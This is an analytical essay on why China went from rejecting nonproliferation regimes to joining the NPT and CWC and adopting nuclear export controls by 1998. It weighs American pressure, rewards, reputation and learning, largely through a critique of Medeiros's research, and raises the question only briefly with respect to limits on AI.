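# Why China moved from rejecting nonproliferation regimes to adopting export controls in the 1990s, and what that suggests for AI

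## What China objected to, and what it had adopted by 1998

In the early 1980s China rejected the international rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, and its companies sold nuclear goods abroad with almost no conditions. By the middle of 1998 it had joined the main treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons and had published rules requiring a government licence for nuclear exports. The change was real but incomplete, since Chinese companies kept supplying missile technology to Pakistan and Iran. The four main explanations are concern for China's reputation, American sanctions, bargains that combined threats with rewards, and a change of mind among Chinese officials. People who hope China will accept international limits on artificial intelligence have reason to ask which of these explain the earlier change.

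The nonproliferation regime is the collection of treaties, supplier groups and national rules that aim to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Export controls are national rules that ban the sale abroad of listed goods, technology or know-how, or require a license for it.

### Treaties and clubs

Two of the arrangements discussed here are treaties that any state may join, one on nuclear weapons and one on chemical weapons. Three others are informal groups of exporting countries that agree on what to sell and on what terms.

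The central agreement is the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, whose text is published by UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries meet this definition: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China, which first tested in 1964. These five promise not to hand over nuclear weapons or help anyone else make them. All other members promise not to acquire them and to let inspectors check. In exchange, all members get a right to peaceful nuclear technology and undertake to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

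On exports the NPT is thin. Members may not supply nuclear material, or equipment specially made for processing it, to a non-nuclear state unless inspections come with the sale. But there is no list of the equipment in question. As Medeiros (2002), in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, points out, the treaty also lacks any requirement to adopt export controls and any formal means of enforcement. (The work is a doctoral dissertation that draws on interviews with Chinese and American officials, and it is the fullest account of the nuclear side of this history.)

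The inspectors come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. They use a system of visits and bookkeeping, called safeguards, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Safeguards can cover a single site or everything nuclear that a country has, in which case they are "full-scope". A supplier that requires safeguards only on the reactor it is selling can do business with a country that is making bombs at another site.

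The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force on 29 April 1997, bans chemical weapons for all members, unlike the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which exempts five nuclear-weapon states from its ban. CWC members make declarations and observe lists of restricted chemicals. Because those chemicals are widely used in ordinary industry, the treaty covers what the Carnegie Endowment's *China's Progress on Proliferation* (2001) calls "a very large industrial domain".

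The oldest of the clubs, the Zangger Committee, formed because the NPT did not list the equipment it covered. According to the committee's *History*, fifteen supplier states met informally in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, chaired by the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to settle what that equipment was. They drew up a "trigger list" of items whose export triggers safeguards. Before selling a listed item to a non-nuclear state, a member wants an assurance that nobody will use it for explosives, IAEA safeguards on it, and no re-export unless the next buyer also accepts safeguards. Each member declares that it will apply these terms through its own legislation, but the terms are not legally binding between members.

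In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a reactor Canada had sold it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) began meeting the next year and published its guidelines in 1978. In 1992 it added a second list for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and weapons uses. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* gives machine tools and lasers as examples. The NSG also adopted a much tougher condition that year. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, buyers had to put all their present and future nuclear activities under safeguards, not just the plant they were buying for.

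No treaty covers missile exports, only the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a group of countries formed in 1987 that describes itself as "an informal political understanding". It focuses on rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*, members apply "a strong presumption to deny" sales of complete systems of that kind but promise only caution on components and materials, and no member can veto another's exports.

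### The case against the regime

China refused to sign the NPT in 1968. In an editorial that Medeiros quotes, the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, called the treaty "a big nuclear collusion" between the United States and the Soviet Union and "an indenture imposed on non-nuclear states". Ten years later Chinese leaders still called it a "conspiracy".

Beneath the abuse, China was arguing that countries build nuclear weapons because they fear countries that already have them. It spoke from experience, since by one historian's count the United States had threatened it with nuclear attack seven times in the 1950s. On this view, the growth of the superpowers' arsenals ("vertical" proliferation) causes the spread of weapons to new countries ("horizontal" proliferation). A treaty that restricts only the newcomers leaves that cause in place and preserves the superpowers' lead. China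 concluded that the superpowers had to disarm first, and that until they did, stopping the spread was their responsibility and not China's. Qian Jiadong, China's first disarmament ambassador, was still making this case in 1985, when he told a meeting in Geneva that looking only at horizontal proliferation was "one-sided and incomprehensive".

The treaty's text gives this considerable support. States without nuclear weapons accept a flat ban on acquiring them, enforced by inspectors, while the disarmament duty has no deadline, numerical targets or inspectors.

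China also objected on trade grounds. Medeiros reports that Chinese strategists saw the NPT as a pretext for limiting legitimate nuclear business with developing countries, and that some in the nuclear industry came to suspect Washington of using nonproliferation to win market share. This complaint applies even more to the supplier clubs than to the treaty. A few advanced exporters wrote rules about what everyone else could buy, and neither the buyers nor a later seller like China helped write them. This exclusion was partly deliberate. Kissinger, then US secretary of state, had a choice between a "low visibility" meeting of the most advanced nuclear states and a large public conference, according to a memorandum in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*. He chose the small meeting, probably because it would be easier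 to manage.

China kept making this part of the complaint after it changed course. On 16 October 1997, the day China entered the Zangger Committee, its ambassador Li Changhe told the other members that nonproliferation must not become "an excuse for discrimination" against developing countries. The Wisconsin Project's *China*, a collection adapted from a congressman's statement in a debate on sanctions, quotes the speech directly, though whoever chose the extracts was not trying to flatter Beijing.

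Medeiros thinks China's stated principles mostly disguised its interests. It wanted its own bomb and no agreement in the way. The timing of China's statements fits this view. In 1961, three years before the first Chinese test, Premier Zhou Enlai argued that nuclear war would be less likely if all countries had nuclear weapons. A 1963 government statement said that "Whether or not nuclear weapons help peace depends on who possesses them", and favoured possession by socialist countries. By 1965, after China's first successful test, Foreign Minister Chen Yi was calling it "unrealistic to ask China to help make atomic bombs". China reportedly turned down requests from Egypt in the late 1960s and Libya in 1970.

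But simple self-interest can't explain why China stayed outside the NPT for so long afterwards. The treaty would have recognized it as one of five nuclear-weapon states and let it keep its arsenal without compulsory inspections. For the early 1980s, Medeiros points to politics. China saw itself as the leader of the Third World, and Deng Xiaoping had good reason not to drop another of Mao's positions while he was pushing through disputed economic reforms. The charge of unequal duties also doesn't apply to the CWC, under which every member gives up the same weapons.

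### What China sold

China's exports in the 1980s gave other governments a practical reason to want it inside the regime. Pakistan was the most serious case. According to Medeiros, American intelligence indicates that China probably gave Pakistan a basic bomb design and some highly enriched uranium in the early 1980s. The motive was strategic, since a nuclear-armed Pakistan would balance India. China made most of its other nuclear sales for money. South Africa bought 60 tonnes of heavy water, which certain reactors need, and even India bought between 130 and 250 tonnes, both without safeguards. In 1983 China agreed to supply Algeria with a research reactor, also without safeguards. Chinese officials gave an American ambassador a copy of the contract in 1988, but his office failed to pass it on, and Washington became alarmed only in 1991, after satellites detected the building site. China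 also delivered medium-range missiles to Saudi Arabia in 1988, and Chinese aerospace firms found customers elsewhere in the Middle East, South Asia and North Africa. The Chinese government hardly supervised the nuclear trade. Companies negotiated their own contracts, often through middlemen who may not have told them where the goods would end up.

### Five things a government can do

"China joined the regime" can mean several things, and a cause that explains one of them may not explain another. Medeiros describes five successive steps: accepting the regime's principles, joining its treaties, complying with them, turning them into domestic regulations, and actively supporting the regime at international conferences. The first four are useful for explaining China's exports, but the fifth matters less than promises to do more than the treaties require, which Medeiros treats separately.

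Accepting a principle means saying publicly that the aim is right. Premier Zhao Ziyang did this in a toast at the White House in January 1984, when he said, "We do not advocate or encourage nuclear proliferation." China and the United States were then negotiating an agreement on civilian nuclear trade, which they signed in 1985 but did not implement until 1998. A statement like Zhao's is easy to make, and within months of the toast, reports reached Washington that Chinese scientists had visited Kahuta, the plant where Pakistan enriched uranium for its weapons programme.

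The date a country joined a treaty is a matter of record, but judging whether it complied requires knowing what it exported and what the treaty forbids, and the second is often harder to determine. In the mid-1990s, more than two years after China joined the NPT, a Chinese state company sold Kahuta about 5,000 ring magnets, which are parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Some members of the US Congress wanted sanctions for what looked like a violation. Chinese diplomats never formally admitted the sale, but argued that exporting such magnets broke no commitment because they were not on any list that China had accepted.

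To write a commitment into domestic rules, a government has to publish a regulation that lists the controlled goods, requires a licence to export them and sets penalties. China had no such regulation for nuclear exports before 1997. It had a general trade law from 1984 and some unpublished internal regulations, which did not cover dual-use goods or set punishments. A government without such a regulation can make a commitment sincerely and still not know what its companies are doing. Foreign Ministry officials told Americans privately that they had not known about the magnets.

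Finally, a state can make a beyond-treaty pledge, which goes further than any treaty it has joined. In October 1997 China assured the United States that it would not begin any new nuclear cooperation with Iran. The NPT did not require this, since Iran was a member and the treaty protects peaceful nuclear trade between members.

Governments can accept a treaty's obligations before they join the treaty. When China joined the IAEA, it promised to require safeguards on all its nuclear exports, eight years before it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which contains that requirement.

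### The record from 1984 to 1998

Most of the dates below come from *China's Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2002), a briefing for the US Congress, and from a fact sheet by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2004). Compliance has no entries because it can't be dated to a single day.

| Date | What China did | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 1984 | Entered the IAEA, having promised to require safeguards on its nuclear exports | Joining an organisation; beyond-treaty pledge |
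| January 1984 | Premier Zhao Ziyang disowned nuclear proliferation at the White House | Accepting a principle |
| September 1988 | Signed an agreement for IAEA safeguards in China (in force September 1989) | Beyond-treaty pledge |
| 10 August 1991 | Premier Li Peng announced a decision "in principle" to sign the NPT | Decision to join |
| December 1991 | The legislature approved NPT membership | Domestic approval |
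| 1991–1992 | Promised to abide by the MTCR, without becoming a member | Beyond-treaty pledge |
| 9 March 1992 | Acceded to the NPT | Joining a treaty |
| January 1993 | Signed the CWC | Signature only |
| February 1993 | Undertook to report all its nuclear material imports and exports to the IAEA | Beyond-treaty pledge |
| December 1995 | Issued regulations on controlled chemicals | Domestic rule |
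| 11 May 1996 | Promised no assistance to nuclear facilities without safeguards | Beyond-treaty pledge, at least on China's narrow reading of the NPT |
| 25 April 1997 | Ratified the CWC | Joining a treaty |
| 10 September 1997 | Issued nuclear export regulations | Domestic rule |
| 16 October 1997 | Entered the Zangger Committee | Joining a supplier club |
| October 1997 | Assured the United States that it would start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran | Beyond-treaty pledge |
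| 17 June 1998 | Issued regulations on dual-use nuclear exports | Domestic rule |

The NPT takes up three rows because China joined in three steps. In August 1991, Premier Li Peng told Toshiki Kaifu, the visiting Japanese prime minister, that China would join. The Los Angeles Times' *China Agrees to Sign Global Nuclear Treaty* reported that he did not say when. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress approved the decision in December, and China became a member on 9 March 1992. Newspapers wrote of "signing", but the treaty had closed for signature when it came into force in 1970. Countries that join later accede instead, and their accession takes legal effect the day they deposit the document. Whatever led China to decide to join must have happened by August 1991.

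The gap is wider for the CWC. A government signs the treaty to show that it means to join, but takes on the full duties only after ratifying it. China deposited its ratification more than four years after signing, and four days before the convention came into force. China also signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests in September 1996 but, like the United States, had not ratified it when Kan wrote in 2002.

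The domestic rules at the bottom of the table added specific controls to China's promises. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the 1997 regulations allowed only companies designated by the State Council (China's cabinet) to export nuclear goods. These companies needed a licence to export and could not give any help to facilities without safeguards. The 1998 regulations also required licences for dual-use goods and made their exporters register.

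By that summer China belonged to both of the open treaties but only one of the three clubs, the Zangger Committee, which was the more lenient of the two that covered nuclear trade. The committee requires safeguards only at the site that receives the goods. The NSG requires full-scope safeguards, which would have ruled out new reactor sales to Pakistan because no inspector visited its weapons plants. According to the Carnegie Endowment, belonging to the Zangger Committee but not the NSG allowed China to help Pakistan with its nuclear power station at Chashma. China applied to join the NSG in January 2004.

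## How to tell outside pressure from change already under way

China had several reasons to publish nuclear export regulations in September 1997. The United States was pressing for them and could offer civilian nuclear trade in return. China's leaders cared about the country's image abroad, and Chinese officials had gradually come to think that detailed public rules were worth having. Any one of these reasons might have been enough. Medeiros calls changes like this "over determined" and admits that it is hard to measure how much each cause contributed.

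Much of the writing lists causes without weighing them. *The Evolution of China's Nonproliferation Policy since the 1990s* names four: growing recognition of the threat, concern for China's image, interest in stable relations with Washington, and American policies meant to change China's conduct. All four may have mattered, but the list doesn't show what China would have done if one had been missing. West's master's thesis, *Putting Reins on the Dragon* (2007), examines nine explanations for China's export controls, ranging from hopes of buying advanced technology to a wish to keep military goods away from Taiwan. Each of the nine would lead us to expect tighter controls after 1992, so the fact that controls tightened doesn't show which explanation is right.

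The documents that might settle the matter are secret. Medeiros could find out which threats and offers the United States made, and what China did next, but not how strong each threat or offer was. He therefore claims only that American pressure and rewards often produced some change. He suspects that more pressure and rewards produced more change, but he doesn't have the data to show it.

### What each cause predicts

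The four explanations become testable once the definitions are narrow enough to conflict.

| Cause | What moves the government | When it should act | What should happen if the cause disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | A cost that another government threatens or imposes | After the threat, and only as far as it takes to end it | Restraint weakens |
| Reward | A benefit that another government offers in exchange | Shortly before delivery, after haggling over terms | China withholds or withdraws its side of the deal |
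| Reputation | A wish to look respectable to other governments | When few countries remain outside and many are watching | Public commitments last, but sales that nobody sees may continue |
| Learning | A new belief about the danger or about China's own interests | After internal opinion has shifted, whether or not anyone is asking | Restraint continues |

Learning here means a change of belief, which the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston distinguishes from adaptation, a change of tactics only. Signing a treaty looks the same whether a government has learned or is protecting its reputation. The two are easier to tell apart later, when a company could make a profitable sale that no foreign government is likely to notice, because concern for reputation then gives the government little reason to block it.

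Pressure and reward are also hard to separate when one side is withholding trade. The 1985 nuclear cooperation agreement was not implemented for thirteen years. Americans could describe its revival as a reward for good conduct, while a Chinese official could reasonably see the delay as a punishment, since both governments had already signed.

Outside pressure can also start a change that learning then keeps going. A government under pressure needs people who understand what the other side is demanding, and those people may come to agree with some of it.

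### Medeiros's model

In Medeiros's model, American policy is the cause and China's changed conduct is the effect. He sorts the American tools into four kinds:

- Economic incentives were access to American trade and to civilian and military technology. Agreements on nuclear power and on satellite launches mattered most.
- Economic disincentives were trade sanctions, threatened or actual.
- Political incentives included the personal involvement of senior officials, the prospect of better relations, and changes in American policy on matters such as Taiwan.
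- Political disincentives were formal protests, the embarrassment that came with sanctions, and breaks in relations.

Whether these tools worked depended on three conditions inside China. One was norm acceptance, the extent to which Chinese officials thought a given rule was right or useful. Medeiros judges this from Chinese writings, official statements and China's positions on the main agreements. He expects acceptance to be higher when most other countries support the rule and when it fits China's security interests and historical experience.

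Another condition was institutional capacity. The government needed laws and staff to control exports, and it had to deal with companies that earned money from the exports it was supposed to stop.

The last condition was China's foreign policy priorities. Medeiros quotes a saying among Chinese officials that relations with the United States are "Chinese diplomacy's greatest strategic calculation". When China wanted those relations to improve, American requests carried more weight. But China also wanted a secure Pakistan to check India, and it had growing commercial and strategic interests in Iran. Those priorities conflicted with American requests.

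Comparing nuclear and missile exports shows how the model works. By the later 1990s, conditions for nuclear restraint were fairly good. Support for the NPT had grown in China, the nuclear industry saw commercial value in basic controls, and the industry was small and centralised enough for the government to supervise. Almost all the conditions for missile restraint were unfavourable. Chinese leaders didn't regard the MTCR as an international norm, and strategists didn't think of missiles as special weapons. The aerospace industry was large and wanted the sales, and the government found missile exports useful for putting pressure on the United States over its arms sales to Taiwan. American diplomacy produced broad changes in China's nuclear export policy but only a few basic limits on missile exports.

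Medeiros then grades American influence. He calls it "major" where the change probably would not have happened without American action, and "supportive" where American action sped up or deepened a change already under way. The grades measure how much the United States contributed to a change, not how large the change was. He grades American influence on China's missile commitments as "major" because hardly anyone else was pushing for them, even though the commitments were narrow and China repeatedly reinterpreted them.

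A model with three adjustable conditions can be hard to prove wrong, because one can call the conditions favourable whenever pressure works and unfavourable whenever it fails. Medeiros can avoid this circularity only by measuring the conditions separately from the outcome. That is possible for institutional capacity, since one can count laws and staff. It is harder for norm acceptance, which he measures partly by official statements and China's position on treaties, because accepting principles and joining agreements are also among the changes he wants to explain. Internal Chinese writings from before a decision are better evidence of norm acceptance than the statement that announced it.

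### The evidence and the grades

Medeiros had more evidence than earlier writers. He complains, with some justification, that most previous explanations of China's behaviour used little or no Chinese material. He interviewed over 40 Chinese officials and scholars, including retired diplomats and people from the army and the defence industry, and over 30 Americans, including former ambassadors and National Security Council officials. He spent ten months of 2000 at a government research institute in Beijing. He also read several years of the Chinese nuclear and aerospace industries' newspapers and some documents restricted to internal circulation.

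Interviews have their own problems, as Medeiros acknowledges. People remember selectively and make themselves look good. American negotiators have a reason to think their negotiations mattered. Medeiros checked important claims against other evidence when he could, but he does not name his Chinese interviewees, so other researchers can't easily repeat his work.

His choice of cases also favours his conclusion. He studied nuclear and missile exports because China changed most there and because the United States had consistently concentrated on them. He discussed chemical weapons only briefly, partly because he lacked good data. Yet China had opposed chemical weapons for decades and remembered Japan's use of them against Chinese troops, while American involvement was limited. A full study of that case would have shown how China acted when it strongly believed in a restriction and faced little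 outside pressure to adopt it.

In a table at the end of his first chapter, Medeiros grades American influence on each Chinese step. He finds none on China's membership in the NPT or the CWC, or on its adoption of the export rules that the CWC required.

He thinks American influence played a supporting role in China's acceptance of nuclear nonproliferation principles in the early 1980s, its entry into the IAEA and the Zangger Committee, its export control regulations, and the growth of a community of Chinese arms control experts. He says the same of China's stricter compliance, including on the Algerian reactor, its limits on nuclear trade with Iran in the early 1990s, and its May 1996 promise not to assist nuclear facilities that lacked safeguards.

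He finds major influence in two areas. The first is missiles, where China promised to follow the MTCR's guidelines, later widened that promise, and made a further pledge in November 2000. The second is commitments that went beyond any treaty, in which China agreed to end nuclear cooperation with Iran, stop selling it C-801 and C-802 anti-ship cruise missiles, and control more chemicals than the CWC required.

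The remaining category is negative influence. American plans for missile defence, which Chinese leaders saw as a threat to their own deterrent, made China more sceptical of arms control, less interested in new multilateral agreements, and more willing to break some promises to Washington. Medeiros also thinks the plans increased the pace and scope of China's strategic modernization. He attributes part of this reaction to how Washington had obtained the promises, since years of bargaining had taught Chinese officials to treat nonproliferation pledges as political favours that depended on good relations. *Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy*, a presentation by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies to a US commission, also reports that Beijing was increasingly linking its commitments to missile defence and American arms sales to Taiwan. This isn't entirely independent evidence, because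 Medeiros worked at the centre.

Medeiros's grades for American influence don't always match his text. He writes that there is "little evidence" that China would have interpreted its NPT duties strictly without American intervention. By his own definition that is major influence, but the table grades it as supportive for strict compliance. He also says that American intervention produced China's public export control laws, and elsewhere that China may already have been moving towards them. His best-known finding is that Washington had little to do with China's joining the treaties and much to do with its strictness afterwards. The part about strictness can be read as a strong claim, that China would otherwise have gone on reading its obligations loosely, or as a weaker one, that it would have become stricter anyway, but later and less thoroughly.

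"No influence" also needs careful reading. In *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus*, Medeiros (2001) calls two conditions "necessary (and possibly sufficient)" for China to join the NPT: an easing of the arms race between the superpowers and growing support for the treaty among developing countries. He rules out a decisive effect from American policy aimed at China, but because the United States was one of the two superpowers, American policy aimed at Moscow could still have had an effect.

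### Four rival explanations

Medeiros considers four other explanations and rejects each as incomplete. One is that China was joining international trade, treaties and organisations generally, and would have accepted nonproliferation along with the rest. He largely concedes this for the NPT. For the IAEA, he claims only that Washington probably sped up China's entry by making membership a condition of nuclear trade. His case is much stronger for missiles, because there was no near-universal missile treaty for China to join and he found little sign that it would have limited those exports unasked. The nuclear export regulations fall in between, given his own evidence that China may already have been moving toward them.

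Frieman argues in *China, Arms Control, and Non-Proliferation* that China's performance between 1985 and 2001 was acceptable by international standards, though it did not always meet American expectations. If that is right, some of what Washington called better compliance was China accepting additional American terms. Integration could then explain why China accepted the ordinary obligations, and American policy could explain why it accepted the extra ones.

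Another rival explanation is that China supported treaties and resisted supplier clubs. Medeiros answers that this can't account for China's uneven conduct within the nuclear field, where it joined the treaty and then argued about what the treaty meant. He is right, but he absorbs the idea more than he refutes it, because he counts Chinese attitudes to different kinds of agreement as part of norm acceptance. The distinction also fits his grades for American influence fairly well. The two agreements that he thinks China joined without American influence are both treaties, while the missile promises he credits to the United States concern a club. The Zangger Committee fits less well, because it is a club and he considers American influence on China's entry only supportive.

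Medeiros finds little evidence that countries other than the United States pushed China to change. Britain and France linked nuclear trade to IAEA membership in the 1980s, but they were following the American lead. Israel probably helped persuade China to cancel a missile sale to Syria, though he can't tell how much. By his count, the United States imposed sanctions on China six times for its weapons-related exports, and no other country did so. But he interviewed mainly Chinese and American officials, so he would have heard mainly about dealings between their two countries.

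In an earlier paper, *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (2000), Medeiros and Bates Gill, another specialist on Chinese security policy, gave other countries a larger part in the pressure on China to stop testing nuclear weapons. Japan suspended its grant aid after a Chinese test in May 1995, and three Central Asian governments near the test site formally protested. When China announced in July 1996 that it would stop, it cited the appeal of "the vast number of non-nuclear-weapon states". The two findings are compatible because many governments cared about Chinese tests and the treaty banning them, but few besides the United States were prepared to spend years arguing about particular exports.

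Medeiros finds domestic forces the least convincing explanation. The political scientist Hu Weixing had argued that China's civilian nuclear industry wanted better export controls because they would help it obtain foreign reactor technology. Medeiros replies that the industry also wanted to export, and that its companies kept pursuing business with Iran, Algeria and Pakistan after China had joined the IAEA and the NPT. This shows that the industry had mixed motives, but not that it lacked the one Hu identified. The industry wanted foreign reactors, and the United States was withholding its own until China's conduct improved. Medeiros calls the American side of this bargain an economic incentive, but it could work only if someone in China wanted the reactors, and Hu was describing that demand.

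### The 2007 book

Medeiros turned the dissertation into a book, *Reluctant Restraint* (Medeiros 2007), without changing its main claim. American diplomacy still plays a "significant and enduring role", the phrase he had used in 2002. He kept the same four case studies and moved the end of the period from 2001 to 2004. He also altered three chapter titles, but these are changes of emphasis at most. The nuclear chapter went from "A Gradual Convergence: The US, China and Nuclear Nonproliferation" to "A gradual engagement: China and nuclear nonproliferation", and the missile chapter went from "Constant Bickering" to "Reluctant participant". The missile defence chapter kept its main title, and he added the United States and arms control to its subtitle.

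The additional years matter more because they can be used to test the original argument. In June 2002, Medeiros described China's missile restraint as weak and dependent on relations with Washington. Later that year, China published regulations on missile exports. These fit his model if China issued them to keep its November 2000 promise to the United States to do so, but less well if it had by then found its own reasons.

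The reviews that the publisher chose to quote are full of praise. Edward Friedman of the University of Wisconsin called the book "a magisterial study of encyclopedic breadth", and Jing-dong Yuan of the Monterey Institute thought it the most comprehensive analysis to date. A review in the *Nonproliferation Review* described its analytical framework as rigorous. Yuan had been a close colleague of Medeiros and had read drafts of the dissertation, and the journal belongs to the centre where both men worked. The quotations are good evidence that specialists valued the research, but none of them deals with how much credit the United States deserves, so they don't show that the reviewers had checked the book's grades.

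### Four tests

The simplest test is timing, since a threat or an offer can't have caused a decision that came before it. But timing can easily make American influence look greater than it was. Nonproliferation came up at virtually every meeting between American and Chinese presidents after the two countries normalised relations, so almost anything China did followed some American request. The sequence is stronger evidence of American influence when the American action was specific and had a date, such as the lifting of a particular sanction, and China's response was equally specific.

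Another consideration is what China would probably have done without the pressure, for which there may be indirect evidence. If officials were already drafting a regulation before Washington asked for one, American influence was supportive at most. If ministries were opposing the rule and companies were still signing contracts when Washington asked, the case for major influence is stronger. Medeiros has only anecdotal evidence of earlier movement on the nuclear regulations, so his grade for them is less secure than his grade for missiles.

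Comparing weapon types keeps the Chinese and American governments the same while the rules and industries vary. If pressure were all that mattered, China should have been at least as careful with missiles as with nuclear goods, since the United States had sanctioned it repeatedly over missiles. If belief mattered too, restraint should have been firmest where Chinese officials accepted the rule. The comparison is imperfect because several conditions vary together. Nuclear goods had a widely accepted treaty, a small industry and a large American reward, while missiles had neither the treaty nor the small industry. If China was more careful with nuclear goods, that shows pressure wasn't enough on its own, but not which of the other conditions mattered.

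The remaining test is whether China made a sacrifice that no treaty required. Ending nuclear cooperation with Iran is the clearest example. The NPT allowed that trade, so a wish to be a member in good standing can't easily explain giving it up. A bargain is the more likely explanation if another government asked for the sacrifice and offered something in return, while learning is more likely if nobody asked. The sacrifice has to be real, however. A government loses little by promising to give up a sale that has already fallen through, and may be glad to get something in return.

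## Reputation: why China joined the nuclear and chemical treaties

A government concerned for its reputation may value other governments' respect in itself, or it may want the benefits that come with good standing, such as aid, loans and visits from foreign leaders. If it wants respect, it may join a treaty that brings it no money, but if it mainly wants money, it has little reason to join when the money is coming anyway.

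One clue to the officials' motives is whose opinion they had in mind. Developing countries could offer China friendship and diplomatic support but very little cash, while Japan and the United States had loans and reactors to give or withhold. Officials who worried about how Egypt or Indonesia saw China were probably thinking about standing, while those who worried about Tokyo could have been thinking about standing, aid or both. Chinese officials worried about all of these audiences when they considered the NPT, and some officials had reasons for joining that were unrelated to anyone's opinion.

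### The argument inside the government

Chinese officials began to debate NPT membership in late 1987 or early 1988. The government limited the discussion to a small group, so Medeiros had to reconstruct it from his interviews and a few published articles.

Officials in the small community working on arms control in China had noticed that China rejected the treaty on principle even though it had already promised most of what the treaty would require and would keep its arsenal if it joined. Joining seemed to require no real sacrifice, so the question became a political one about where China wanted to stand. But China was still giving some help to Pakistan's bomb programme in the second half of the 1980s, so only a generous reading of the rules would have required no sacrifice.

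China had insisted for two decades that the superpowers disarm first, and their progress on arms control was making that position easier to abandon. In November 1985 the United States and the Soviet Union declared that neither could win a nuclear war, and accepted special responsibility for ending the arms race. In 1987, at about the time the Chinese debate began, they signed a treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. An agreement on conventional forces in Europe followed in November 1990, and by then the two countries' talks on long-range nuclear weapons were well advanced. Chinese officials pointed to all of these when Medeiros interviewed them. He thinks the easing of the arms race mattered especially to the army.

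China demanded more before it would negotiate over its own weapons. In the early 1980s, as Gill and Medeiros note, it had said it would consider joining strategic arms talks once the superpowers had cut their nuclear arsenals by half. By 1988 it wanted "drastic" or "substantial" reductions first, which let it decide how much was enough. So the same superpower agreements persuaded China to join a treaty that left its arsenal alone, but not to negotiate over that arsenal. They probably did more to give China a respectable reason to change its old position than to resolve the concern behind it.

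China had more difficulty dismissing the growth of the treaty's membership. Medeiros lists Egypt, Uganda, Vietnam, North Korea, Colombia and Saudi Arabia among the countries that joined between 1980 and 1988. China had presented its refusal to join partly as a defence of the developing world against an unequal bargain. As developing countries accepted that bargain, staying out no longer showed solidarity with them.

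In a spring 1990 article that Medeiros quotes at length, Colonel Zou Yunhua, an arms control expert in the Chinese army, observed that few arms control treaties had as many members as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and took this as a sign of what the international community wanted. She called the members' commitments "a legally protective screen for non-proliferation efforts". She also credited the treaty with holding back "threshold states", the countries close to having a bomb. She still mentioned the old criticism of the treaty, but attributed it to others, reporting that many members thought it had "quite some defects".

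Much of Zou's case is about danger. She warned that civilian nuclear technology could serve weapons programmes, that equipment useful to those programmes, such as explosives, was for sale on the world market, and that designs and know-how were leaking between countries. Her article appeared more than a year before France's announcement and Kaifu's visit, so neither can have prompted it. But it came after the Tiananmen killings of June 1989, and Zou may have written it to support a change her superiors already favoured. Still, if her colleagues believed what she wrote about leaking technology, some of them wanted the treaty because they thought it worked.

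Others argued that the NPT could help prevent new nuclear powers in East Asia, such as Japan or Taiwan. Medeiros cites a June 1988 article by Yu Zhiyong in a Chinese journal for this argument. Japan already belonged to the treaty, so China's signature would not have placed any new duty on it. The argument has to be that other countries would find the treaty harder to abandon if every nuclear power belonged to it. That is a sensible but rather indirect reason for joining, and Medeiros does not show how many officials held it.

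China's nuclear industry wanted American reactors. The United States had made NPT membership a key condition for putting the 1985 nuclear cooperation agreement into effect, and Medeiros writes that this persuaded the industry to support joining. The reward was purely material. It also came from the United States, so his evidence fits "little influence" better than his conclusion that American policy had no influence on China's accession. The reactors can't have been the main reason China joined, since other officials had their own reasons. In any case, joining did not bring the reactors, because the agreement stayed dormant for another six years.

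By August 1990 the debate had gone far enough for China to send diplomats to observe the treaty's fourth review conference, where members assessed how the treaty was working. The diplomats could see how the meetings ran and judge whether the treaty had a future. China had approached the Geneva disarmament conference in much the same way a decade earlier.

### What a Chinese negotiator remembered

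In *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (Heilmann 2016), Sha, who led much of China's arms control diplomacy in the 1990s, described the change of policy. He recalled that other countries had negotiated the NPT before the People's Republic entered the United Nations. Since China had no hand in writing the treaty, he said, the natural response was "Why should we join?" Deng Xiaoping's opening to the world then gave China relations with nearly all the major powers, and agreements between the two military blocs followed. "We changed our position because the trend was very clear," Sha said. In his view, China was a big country and ought at least to show that it was willing to cooperate, while keeping some of its objections.

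Sha was speaking a quarter of a century later, and he dated China's accession to 1993 instead of 1992. He may still have remembered the atmosphere more accurately. He described a government that didn't want to stand against a movement nearly everyone else had joined, and he did not mention aid or reactors as a reason for joining.

Sha gave a fuller account of the nuclear treaty's 1995 conference, where members had to decide whether to extend it for a fixed period or indefinitely. He had spent years working with the Americans for an indefinite extension. When he reached New York, he learned that Beijing had decided to support 25 years at most. He says he got the decision reversed with three arguments. Many of the countries sponsoring the indefinite extension were small, poor and on excellent terms with China, so voting against them "would be politically wrong". With a 25-year limit, ambitious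 governments would also know they had 25 years to prepare a bomb. And more than 90 of the treaty's 178 members had already sponsored the proposal, enough to pass it whatever China did.

Sha gives himself the leading role in this story, and he told Heilmann that he had never told it before, so there is little to check it against. Still, he put the wishes of developing countries first among his arguments and called that "a very powerful argument", even though their governments could do little for China's economy. If Sha judged his superiors correctly, they cared about China's standing with developing countries even when it brought no economic benefit.

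### Why 1991

None of this explains why the debate ended in the summer of 1991, after more than three years. Medeiros attributes the timing to China's isolation after June 1989, when the army killed demonstrators in Beijing. He thinks the wish to escape that isolation mattered particularly to the senior leaders who had to approve the controversial decision to join. It gave them a reason to accept the case that arms control specialists had already made.

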